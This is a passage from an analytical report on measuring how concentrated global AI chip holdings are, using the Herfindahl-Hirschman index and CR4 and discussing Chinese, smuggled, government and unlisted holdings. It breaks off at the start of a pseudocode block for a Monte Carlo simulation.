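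Most large contracts are much longer, though. SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical, and during that time the user decides what the chips do. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Owning chips has not been enough to make a company a leading developer. Microsoft and Amazon own far more chips than either lab uses, but Epoch AI considers their own work on large models less mature than Google's or Meta's.

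Owners can also depend on their tenants. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic's promise to pay allows other companies to finance the data centres it will use.

The disagreement is therefore largely about time horizon. An index should count chips by user if it measures who can train large models this year, and by owner if it measures who could stop those users or who will have the chips when today's contracts end. In a count by owner, chips held by a special-purpose vehicle should be assigned to whoever controls it.

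A user's vulnerability also depends on how many suppliers it has, which neither index shows. Hirschman first used his index to measure a country's dependence on its trading partners. A lab's dependence on its suppliers can be measured the same way, by squaring each supplier's share of the lab's computing power and adding the results. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and two suppliers give an HHI of at least 5,000. In 2026 it added SpaceX and CoreWeave, which lowered the minimum to 2,500, but its actual HHI will be higher if Amazon and Google still provide most of its chips.

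## How should Chinese holdings be counted?

The base table puts all Chinese companies in one row, with 5.5% of the stock. Epoch AI groups them because it can infer that certain chips went to companies based in mainland China, but not which companies. Apart from Huawei's chips, the row consists almost entirely of Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought legally. These include A100s from before the first US export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, and the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the rules. AMD disclosed $390 million of sales in 2025 of the MI308X, its model for China. Epoch AI divides that by a price of $12,000 per chip to get 32,500 chips, or about 2% of the category.

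The Chinese government does not necessarily own the chips in this category. Some of the buyers may be state-owned, as China's large telecom operators are, but most well-known Chinese AI developers are private companies.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. It also assigns every H20 to China, although Nvidia sold about $500 million worth, or only about 6,000 H100e, to a customer elsewhere. Epoch AI also leaves out China's other chip designers, which matters more. ChinaTalk estimates that nine of them, led by Alibaba's chip division, have sold chips totaling about 204,000 H100e. Adding these to both the Chinese row and the total would lower the baseline HHI from 1,258 to 1,234.

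### Estimates by company and official figures

Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk gives total holdings for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or the telecom operators. Epoch AI has left a breakdown by company for future work. ChinaTalk breaks its estimate down by chip maker, which does not show who owns the chips. For example, Alibaba's chip division has sold about 470,000 chips, but ChinaTalk does not report how many Alibaba kept.

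The available clues are about later purchases and plans. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each recently obtained roughly 10,000 H200s, equal to 0.05% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported plan by the AI developer DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

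The HHI barely depends on how the 5.5% is divided among companies. If n companies held equal shares of it, they would add 30.25 / n points, or about 3 points for ten companies. If one company held half and ten others split the rest equally, they would add about 8 points.

Official Chinese figures cover the whole country and use a different unit. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second. The comment does not give the precision, which changes the result by a factor of two:

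at 16 bits: 1,590,000 / 0.989 = 1.6 million H100e

at 8 bits: 1,590,000 / 1.979 = 0.8 million H100e

The base table's 1.1 million lies between these, so the official figure supports little more than its order of magnitude. Hart reports that China's industry ministry aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS (9.8 million petaFLOPS) by 2030, about six times the figure in the speech. That target would be about 10 million H100e at 16 bits or 5 million at 8 bits.

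### Three treatments

| Treatment of Chinese companies | Total (million H100e) | HHI | CR4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the total | 18.9 | 1,409 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Included as many small holders | 20.0 | 1,258 | 66% | 7.9 |
| Included as one holder | 20.0 | 1,289 | 66% | 7.8 |

Leaving Chinese companies out raises the HHI by 151 points, five times as much as merging them into one holder.

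The case for leaving out Chinese holdings is that export controls have split the market. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best US chips, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei has sold few chips abroad, because they are less competitive and buyers could face US penalties. An analyst who wants to know how many potential suppliers a European AI developer has might reasonably ignore chips in China. The index then covers only the stock outside Chinese ownership and should be labeled that way. The analyst should also remove smuggled chips, which are mostly in the unlisted row. Removing these as well, using Epoch AI's central estimate of 0.66 million H100e, raises the HHI to about 1,513 and CR4 to 72%. If the index is meant to cover the world's chips, though, leaving out Chinese holdings has the same flaw as dividing by the seven named companies' total.

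Counting Chinese companies as many small holders is the best default because squaring each company's share separately would probably add only a few points to the index. It is also consistent with the rest of the base table, where every share in the sum of squares belongs to one company.

Treating China as one holder requires an argument about control. The Chinese government influences which chips its companies can buy. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restrictions in July 2025. According to Crawford, it had also let in some H200s by November 2026 but had not approved large-scale imports. But limiting what companies can buy gives the government much less control than deciding what they compute would. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations is enough to establish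 government control.

Anyone who merges Chinese companies because their government could direct them has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to US companies. All seven named companies in the base table are American. Merging them too would give an HHI of at least 78.5² + 5.5², or about 6,193, nearly five times the 1,289 that results from merging only the Chinese companies. One possible reason to treat the countries differently is that the Chinese government might take charge of its companies' chips in a crisis while US companies kept competing. An analyst considering that scenario can report 1,289 beside the baseline and state the assumption.

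### Smuggled chips

The Chinese row leaves out Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e of these chips by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), well above the 400,000 H100e that Chinese customers bought from Nvidia officially.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

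Most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI divides the reported amount by an assumed detection rate, with a median of 25%. Dividing all 282,000 H100e by 0.25 would give 1.13 million, but the estimate from this method is only 530,000 because the model also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. For example, it counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Compared with the estimate at 25%, the estimate would be 2.5 times as high at 10% and less than a third as high at 80%.

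The other method starts with sellers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller / share of chips that pass through sellers

Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales. About 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

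Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. The combined range is narrower than either model's range. This narrowing is justified only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. The errors are not fully independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

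ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e, but its interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's. About half the gap arises because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwells, which makes its average smuggled chip worth 1.42 H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.20.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of computing power to dollars, a $3 billion gap would correspond to about 170,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, or a quarter of the median estimate.

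More recent evidence suggests larger flows. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure refers to IT power, it equals roughly 1.0 million H100e if the chips are all H100s, or 1.8 million if they are all B200s. The estimate dates from December 2026 and includes another year of shipments, so it does not show that the estimate for the end of 2025 is too low.

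### Moving smuggled chips between rows

Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Epoch AI's sales data cover all sales of the leading chips, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigned to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI were smuggled, since most known cases involve server makers or small Asian cloud companies. The smuggled chips must therefore be in the unlisted row, and the correction moves them from there to the Chinese row.

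| Smuggled chips (million H100e) | Chinese holdings (million H100e) | Chinese share | HHI with China as one holder | CR4 with China as one holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 5.5% | 1,289 | 66% |
| 0.29 (low end) | 1.39 | 7.0% | 1,307 | 66% |
| 0.66 (median) | 1.76 | 8.8% | 1,336 | 66% |
| 1.60 (high end) | 2.70 | 13.5% | 1,441 | 68% |

If Chinese companies count as many small holders, the HHI is 1,258 in every row, because the smuggled chips move between two groups whose shares the analyst does not square. If China counts as one holder, it passes Meta and enters the top four once smuggled chips exceed 1.2 million H100e. At the high end, it also passes Amazon and ranks third.

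Adding the smuggled chips to the total instead of moving them would count them twice. With the median estimate, this error would raise the total to 20.66 million and lower the baseline HHI by 79 points, to 1,179.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that they neither own nor import. ChinaTalk estimates that they had remote access to about 1.03 million H100e outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is nearly as much as the whole Chinese row. The largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides to ByteDance. The estimate also covers projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia and adds an allowance for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest US cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. It considers this the least certain part of its estimate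 for China.

In an index of owners, these chips count toward Oracle and the other companies that own them, and they count toward Chinese companies only in an index of users. ChinaTalk's full estimate of 2.8 million H100e, which includes owned, smuggled and rented chips, is 14% of the world total. If all Chinese companies counted as one user with 14% of the chips in operation, they would rank above OpenAI and raise the HHI of use from 325 to about 520. Counting them as separate companies would raise it much less.

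Sources also disagree about how useful rented chips are. ChinaTalk argues that long-distance delays probably prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader replied that distance should not be a barrier to training and that limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

US rules generally allowed this kind of rental until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre will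 provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together. Those already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies.

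If a Malaysian operator replaces a Chinese tenant with a US one, only the index of users changes. Some chips may also change owners, because Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. None of this affects the base table, which describes the end of 2025.

### An index by country

Giving every country one row avoids comparing China with single companies, but the analyst still has to decide what links a chip to a country, such as the chip's location or its owner's headquarters. These criteria can produce very different counts. Liu and Turobov count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one for operations on Swiss territory.

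Epoch AI's ownership data classify chips by where their owner is headquartered. *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, although it notes that most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China. Epoch AI published separate estimates of chip locations in October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

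These two shares contribute 72² + 10², or 5,284 points. The other 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it, and at most 164 points if none of them has a larger share than China. The headquarters index has a much wider range because nobody knows how much of the unlisted row belongs to US companies. Its lower limit is the value if none of it does, and its upper limit is the value if all of it does.

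| What links a chip to a country | US share | Chinese share | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, chips since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 5,280–5,450 |
| Owner's headquarters, end of 2025 | at least 78.5% | 5.5% | 6,190–8,960 |
| Owner's headquarters, with smuggled chips moved to China | at least 78.5% | 8.8% | 6,240–8,390 |

By either measure, the stock is at least as concentrated as it would be if two countries each held half. The US share is higher by headquarters than by location, partly because the hyperscalers build data centres abroad. The dates also differ, since the location estimates include chips from 2026.

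*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the location estimates, states that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. In the holdings behind the base table, Chinese companies have about 15% by number, or 17% with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. The two methods give fairly similar shares for China, although their dates differ.

Customs records are also imperfect, because a chip can cross several borders. Nanos and colleagues explain that Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of restricted chips in China is re-export from the United States. If the location estimates miss some of those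 chips, the US share is too high. Each percentage point of share moved from the United States to China would lower the HHI by about 120 points.

Counting known clusters by country is less reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts Epoch AI's cluster data and warns that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are lower bounds. Pilz and colleagues note that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many clusters are available through the cloud.

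An index by location better shows which governments could physically seize chips or cut off their electricity, while an index by headquarters better shows which governments have legal authority over the owners. Either way, the analyst has to decide whether to count Hong Kong as part of China. US export rules do, but Epoch AI's ownership category covers only mainland companies. Crawford cites Reuters' report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to mainland China. A stockpile of that size equals more than half of the Chinese holdings in the base table, so the decision could noticeably change China's share in an index for 2026.

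## How should government and undisclosed holdings be counted?

The unlisted row of the base table contains 3.2 million H100e, or 16% of the stock. These chips are in the world total because vendors reported revenue from them, but nobody has published a full list of their owners. Other chips are missing from the total, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Naming the owners of unlisted chips can only raise the HHI, but adding missing chips can also lower it, because each existing holding becomes a smaller share of a larger total.

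Secrecy alone does not take chips out of the total. If an intelligence agency bought Nvidia chips through a server maker, Nvidia's revenue would still include them, and they would be counted in the unlisted row.

### Bounds for the unlisted row

If m holders split the unlisted share R (in percent) equally, they add R² / m points to the HHI, the least that m holders can add. Fifty equal holders would add about 5 points, and the contribution approaches zero as m grows.

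The upper bound depends on how large an unlisted holder could be. Moving chips from a smaller holder to a larger one always raises the sum of squares. The maximum therefore comes from filling one holder up to the largest possible size, then the next, until the chips run out. If c is that largest size and q is the number of whole times that c fits into R, then

most the unlisted holders can add = q × c² + (R − q × c)²

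If c is CoreWeave's 4.25%, the 16% divides into three holders of 4.25% and one of 3.25%. Their squared shares add 3 × 18.06 + 10.56, or about 65 points, so the HHI lies between 1,258 and 1,323. Also counting all Chinese companies as one holder would raise the upper bound to 1,353.

| Largest possible unlisted holder | Most the row can add | Highest HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's size (0.6%) | 10 | 1,268 |
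| xAI's size (2.75%) | 43 | 1,301 |
| CoreWeave's size (4.25%) | 65 | 1,323 |
| Oracle's size (5.5%) | 86 | 1,344 |
| Meta's size (11.5%) | 153 | 1,411 |
| The whole row (16%) | 256 | 1,514 |

CoreWeave's size is a reasonable cap because only the hyperscalers are likely to own more Nvidia computing power. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate, which Epoch AI repeats, that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true when size is measured in H100e, those 15 companies together have less than 4.25% of the stock, and any smaller neocloud in the two regions has less than 0.3%. Only an owner that is not a neocloud, or is outside those regions, could then come close to the cap.

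Oracle's size is a more cautious choice. Nvidia's year-end revenue figure covered its "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers". Oracle is the smallest of the five, so no other cloud company should be larger, though the phrase does not strictly rule out a larger buyer of some other kind, such as a government.

### Published methods for incomplete shares

Economists faced the same problem with US census data, which gave the combined share of an industry's largest firms but not each firm's share. Schmalensee (1977), in *Using the H-index of concentration with published data*, looked for substitutes for the HHI that could be calculated without each firm's share. Kwoka (1979), in *Does the Choice of Concentration Ratio Really Matter?*, reports that Schmalensee built twelve plausible indices from census data, compared them with the HHI and found important differences.

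The formula above generalises a result from *Interval estimation of the herfindahl-hirschman index under incomplete market information* (Naldi and Flamini, 2014), which derives strict bounds for markets where only the largest shares are known. Naldi and Flamini found the bounds quite tight even with 30% of the market unknown. Their second paper, *The CR4 index and the interval estimation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2014), calculates the bounds from the top four shares alone. The cap is then the fourth-largest share, since no other firm can be larger.

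Their examples show that the cap can matter more than the size of the unknown part. In smartphone data, the top four makers had 57% of the market, but the fourth had only 3.8%, so no smaller maker could have more than that. The HHI therefore had to lie between 1,313 and 1,473, even though 43% of the market was unknown. The top four US book publishers had 37% of their market, and the HHI could lie anywhere between 355 and 767.

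In the base table, the top four shares alone put the HHI between 1,203 and 1,588. If those four shares are correct, the index is therefore below 1,800, even if nothing is known about Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI or China.

Other methods produce a single estimate. *Hirschman-Herfindahl index determination under incomplete information* (Nauenberg, Basu and Chand, 1997) derives one for the part of the HHI that comes from unattributed market share. *Estimating the Size Distribution of Firms Using Government Summary Statistics* (Golan, Judge and Perloff, 1996) estimates each firm's share from figures such as CR4 and the HHI. These methods are most useful when the bounds are far apart. For the unlisted row, a simple assumption is enough to suggest the likely value. If the largest unlisted holder had 1.6% of the stock and each one after it had 10% less than the one before, their shares would add up to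 16% and contribute about 13 points to the HHI.

### Who the unlisted holders are

Neoclouds are probably the largest group in the row. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as major ones and says there are at least dozens more. Another group is ordinary businesses and AI companies that run their own clusters, for example to keep data private. Tesla's 120,000 H100e is one of the few disclosed holdings. Chips smuggled into China make up about a fifth of the row, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

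The row also includes scientific computing centres. AMD designed its MI300A chip mainly for scientific computing, and the chips went largely to buyers such as US national laboratories. Epoch AI assigns all MI300As to unlisted owners.

### Chips that governments own

The largest public AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found is the US Department of Energy's El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It has about 44,500 MI300As, and You and colleagues estimate that AMD delivered most of them in mid-2024, so they are in the world total. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan's performance in March 2025 at 22% of that of xAI's Colossus, which then had 200,000 Hopper chips. That makes El Capitan worth about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the stock at the end of 2025. Its squared share adds 0.05 of a point to the HHI.

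The size of the public sector as a whole is harder to estimate. Pilz and colleagues count a system as public if a government body or a university owns it. By that definition, the public sector had about 15% of the performance in their dataset in early 2025. Applying 15% to the whole stock would overstate the public share, because the dataset covers public systems much better than private ones. It would give 3 million H100e, nearly the entire unlisted row, and leave almost no room for neoclouds.

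A better estimate starts from the systems in the dataset. US systems total about 850,000 H100e and make up three-quarters of its total performance, so all the systems together come to roughly 1.1 million H100e. The public sector's 15% share is then about 170,000 H100e, or 0.9% of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if the true figure were three times as high, because of undiscovered systems and growth during 2025, governments and universities would have less than 3% of the stock.

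The European Union's public and private systems together came to only 50,000 H100e in March 2025. If public programmes had doubled that by December and a single body owned all of it, that body would have held 0.5% of the global stock and added a quarter of a point to the HHI.

### Sovereign AI

These figures seem to conflict with Nvidia's statement that "sovereign AI" provided about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia sold very roughly 9 million H100e that year, so 15% would be about 1.3 million H100e, or more than 6% of the world's stock. That is several times the estimate for all public systems.

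Governments mostly support sovereign AI projects without owning them. Epoch AI describes sovereign AI as a marketing term for computing projects meant to strengthen a country other than the United States, and says that companies own most of them. Many of the owners are neoclouds. A government can provide money, land or a promise to buy computing time without buying any chips. India's national AI programme, for instance, subsidises the use of chips that private cloud companies own.

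Nvidia says the customers behind this revenue are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own many of the notable clusters outside the United States. Air Street Press lists 13,800 chips at a site in France belonging to the AI developer Mistral, 1,024 at E2E Networks in India and around 1,000 at SK Telecom in South Korea. Mistral's chips, which began operating in mid-2026, amount to about 35,000 H100e.

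A table of companies therefore doesn't need a separate row for sovereign AI, which would count its chips twice because they are already in the unlisted row. Moving 1.3 million H100e out of the unlisted row and treating them as one holder would raise the HHI by about 42 points, but that holder would combine unrelated companies in at least five countries.

Pilz and colleagues classify a system as mixed if it has both public and private owners, or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a private project. That works for a chart of public and private shares, but calculating the HHI requires assigning each chip to one holder. Funding is a poor basis for choosing that holder, because a subsidy does not necessarily let a government decide how the chips are used.

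State-owned companies are harder to classify. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, set up the AI company Humain in 2025. Such a company should have its own row if its managers decide how to use the chips, and be included in the state's row if ministers decide.

### Is a state one holder?

The same test applies to a state's agencies. A department that can move work between its laboratories is one holder, even if private contractors run them, as at most US Energy Department sites. A public university and a defence ministry are separate holders if neither can direct the other's machines and no third body routinely directs both.

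How government holdings are counted hardly affects the HHI at present. Treating every public system as the property of one government would add less than a point if these systems total 170,000 H100e, as estimated, and about 7 points if they total three times that. The choice could matter more if governments began buying as much compute as the hyperscalers.

A state may also be able to requisition chips by legally forcing their owners to hand them over or run particular work. Counting the US government as the holder of the seven named companies' chips, 78.5% of the stock, would have the same effect on the index as merging those companies. To use the chips under such a power, however, the government would need to issue orders, withstand any legal challenges and rely on the companies' staff to keep the machines running. Counting every state this way would also turn the index of companies into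 an index of countries.

A partial requisition has a less obvious effect. Suppose the government took a fraction f of each named company's chips. Then

HHI = (78.5 × f)² + 1,258 × (1 − f)²

If the government took a tenth of the chips, the HHI would fall to about 1,081, because the largest companies would lose chips to a new, mid-sized holder. The index would return to its baseline only when the government had taken about a third of the chips, and would pass 1,800 at just under half. The HHI could therefore fall even as state power increased substantially.

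The better rule is to count a state as the holder of the chips it directs now, and to report the index by country separately for readers who worry about requisition. If a government took over some of Google's data centres, the chips there should move to the government's row even if Google still legally owned them.

### Chips missing from the total

Adding missing chips has two opposing effects on the HHI. The owner's share rises, while everyone else's falls. For a small addition of m units to a total of X, belonging to a holder with share s, the change is approximately

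change in HHI = 200 × (m / X) × (s − HHI / 100)

Missing chips raise the HHI only if their owner already has more than about 12.6% of the stock, a threshold equal to the baseline HHI divided by 100. Every 100,000 H100e added to the base table raises the HHI by about 12 points if the chips are Google's and by 4 if they are Microsoft's. The HHI falls by 1 if they are Meta's and by nearly 13 if they belong to many small owners.

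Meta, for example, says it has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips (Tom's Hardware, *Meta's MTIA chip lineup joins hyperscaler push to replace Nvidia at inference*). SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the MTIA 300 at 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits, about 0.6 of an H100. The MTIA 300 was the only one of four newly announced models already in use in March 2026. Even 500,000 chips that fast would add only 0.3 million H100e, raising CR4 by half a point and lowering the HHI by about 1.

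Counting Microsoft's own chips would raise the HHI. Its Maia 200 exceeds 5 petaflops at 8 bits (Lockwood, *Maia 200*), so each is worth about 2.5 H100e. If Microsoft had owned an illustrative 100,000 of them at the end of 2025, the HHI would have been about 12 points higher.

If the designers that Epoch AI leaves out account for the full 10% of computing power, the missing chips come to 2.2 million H100e. The effect of adding them depends on who owns them, as the table shows.

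| Owner of the missing chips | HHI | CR4 |
|---|---|---|
| Many small owners | 1,019 | 59% |
| One unknown owner | 1,119 | 59% |
| Meta | 1,326 | 69% |
| Microsoft | 1,425 | 69% |

None of these cases reaches 1,800. The Meta and Microsoft rows are extreme cases, in which one company owns everything Epoch AI leaves out, including Chinese chips from untracked designers.

The total also omits some older chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. This excludes Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia chips that was the leading system in 2019. But Summit amounted to less than 4,000 H100e, since Colossus had over 50 times its performance in March 2025. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which offsets part of the gap.

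Nvidia's unsold stock is larger. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 at $21 billion, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and excludes it from the holdings. Thirty percent of the last quarter's sales would be about 0.9 million H100e, though this conversion is rough because companies value inventory at cost and include unfinished parts. Counting these chips as Nvidia's would make it about as large a holder as CoreWeave and lower the HHI to 1,171. An index of who can use computing power should exclude them because they are not yet running in anyone's data centre. Nvidia is also unlikely to be a large hidden user, since it rents computing power for at least some of its AI research and Epoch AI knows of no very large data centres that it owns.

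Epoch AI does not track the L40, a weaker Nvidia data-centre chip, but its total already includes L40 sales because its method converts L40 revenue into H100s. An analyst forecast $2 to 3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. At around $30,000 per H100, that revenue would add 65,000 to 100,000 nonexistent H100s to the total. Adding the L40s without removing those H100s would make the error worse.

### How large would a hidden holder have to be?

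A single hidden holder adds the square of its share if its chips are already in the unlisted row. With 10% of the stock, or 2 million H100e, it adds 100 points. If its chips are missing from the total, they also dilute every other share:

HHI = 10,000 × (S + m²) / (20 + m)²

Here m is the hidden holding, and S is the sum of the squares of the seven named companies' holdings, which is 50.3. All holdings are in millions of H100e.

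| Hidden holding (million H100e) | HHI if in the unlisted row | HHI if missing from the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,258 | 1,258 |
| 0.2 | 1,259 | 1,235 |
| 1.0 | 1,283 | 1,164 |
| 2.0 | 1,358 | 1,123 |
| 3.2 | 1,514 | 1,125 |
| 6.0 | impossible | 1,277 |
| 11.2 | impossible | 1,806 |

A single holder within the unlisted row would need 23% of the stock to push the HHI above 1,800, but the whole row is only 16%. A holder outside the total would need about 5.8 million H100e, more than Google owns, just to bring the HHI back to its baseline, and over 11 million to push it above 1,800. CR4 is even less sensitive to small hidden holdings, because a hidden holder counts toward it only if the holder owns more than Meta's 2.3 million H100e. If one holder owned the whole unlisted row, it would rank third and CR4 would be 70.5%.

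Hiding 2 million H100e would be difficult. The holding would equal 45 El Capitans, or ten times Colossus in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW, so a holding ten times as large would cost $70 billion and need 3 GW. Even with more efficient B200s, the same capacity would need about 1.9 GW, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An owner could spread the chips over many rented buildings, where satellite images would reveal less, but it would still have to buy them from a supplier.

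Supply data could further narrow the estimate of how many chips are missing from the total. Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory the main designers use, and puts the remaining supply under "Other". A secret programme with its own chip design would probably need the same scarce parts, so this remainder limits how many chips it could make. The limit is loose because the remainder also covers Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several other designers. The remainder also cannot be used to identify a secret buyer of ordinary Nvidia chips, whose holding would be in the unlisted row.

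## How does uncertainty about chip numbers carry into the indices?

Most rows of the base table are medians of fairly wide distributions, but the calculations so far treat them as exact. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. Calculating the HHI once with the low end of every company's interval and once with the high end gives a range that is far too wide.

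### Why the ends of the intervals cannot be combined

If the total stayed at 20 million H100e and each of the seven named companies owned 25% more chips than the base table gives it, the HHI would be 1,966. If each owned 25% fewer, it would be 708. But in the high case the seven would own 98% of the stock, leaving 0.4 million H100e for everyone else, and Chinese companies alone have about 1.1 million. Shares have to add up to 100%, so the seven cannot all be underestimated by that much. Even without this limit, if the seven errors were independent, all seven companies would reach the 95th percentile together less than once in a billion draws.

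The errors are not independent, because most of the estimates start from the same figure for Nvidia's total sales. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, its customers own more, and the world total is larger too. Suppose there are 12.6 million Nvidia H100e outside China, of which Microsoft has 3.1 million, Meta 1.8 million, Amazon 1.5 million, Google 1.2 million and Oracle 1.0 million. Now suppose Nvidia actually sold 10% more. CoreWeave's and xAI's holdings stay the same, because their estimates come from data centres and not from sales. All five hyperscalers gain chips, but the HHI falls from 1,258 to 1,230. Google, the largest holder, loses share because most of its chips are TPUs. An analyst who raised the five holdings but left the world total at 20 million would wrongly find that the HHI rises to 1,390.

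Epoch AI warns that overlapping intervals for two companies' Nvidia computing power do not necessarily mean that the company with the lower median estimate could plausibly have more. Both intervals include the uncertainty about Nvidia's total, and with any given total the overlap may disappear.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta has 1.43 to 2.38 million H100e of Nvidia chips and Google has 0.96 to 1.59 million, so the intervals overlap slightly. If an analyst draws the two holdings independently, Google's exceeds Meta's in about 3% of draws. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to about 0.5%.

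Adding the ends of intervals gives too wide a range, even within one company. The interval for Google's TPUs is 3.08 to 4.54 million H100e. Adding the ends of the interval for its Nvidia chips gives 4.04 to 6.13 million for the whole company, but Epoch AI's simulation gives 4.25 to 5.85 million, which is about a quarter narrower. Adding the ends would be correct only if the errors in the two estimates were always in the same direction and of matching degree.

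Epoch AI draws the two numbers independently and calls this a simplification. Their errors could be positively correlated if both numbers reflect the same mistake about Google's overall purchases, or negatively correlated if Google buys fewer Nvidia chips when it has more TPUs. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 would increase the width of the interval for Google's holding from 1.6 million to about 1.9 million H100e, and a correlation of −0.5 would reduce it to about 1.3 million.

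### A joint simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation can avoid these problems by drawing a complete and consistent set of holdings in each run. Epoch AI already estimates ownership with simulations that vary the number of chips and, for Nvidia and AMD, each customer's share. Extending this method to the indices takes six steps.

1. Draw the number of chips that each designer sold. Use the same Nvidia total for all of Nvidia's customers in that draw.
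2. Draw the customers' shares of Nvidia's chips, and scale them to fit what Nvidia has disclosed about its largest customers as a group.
3. Add each company's chips from other designers, such as Google's TPUs.
4. Assign the remaining chips to unlisted holders, and add up the total.
5. Convert the holdings to shares, rank the companies again, and calculate the HHI and CR4.
6. Repeat thousands of times, and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each index.

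In pseudocode:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
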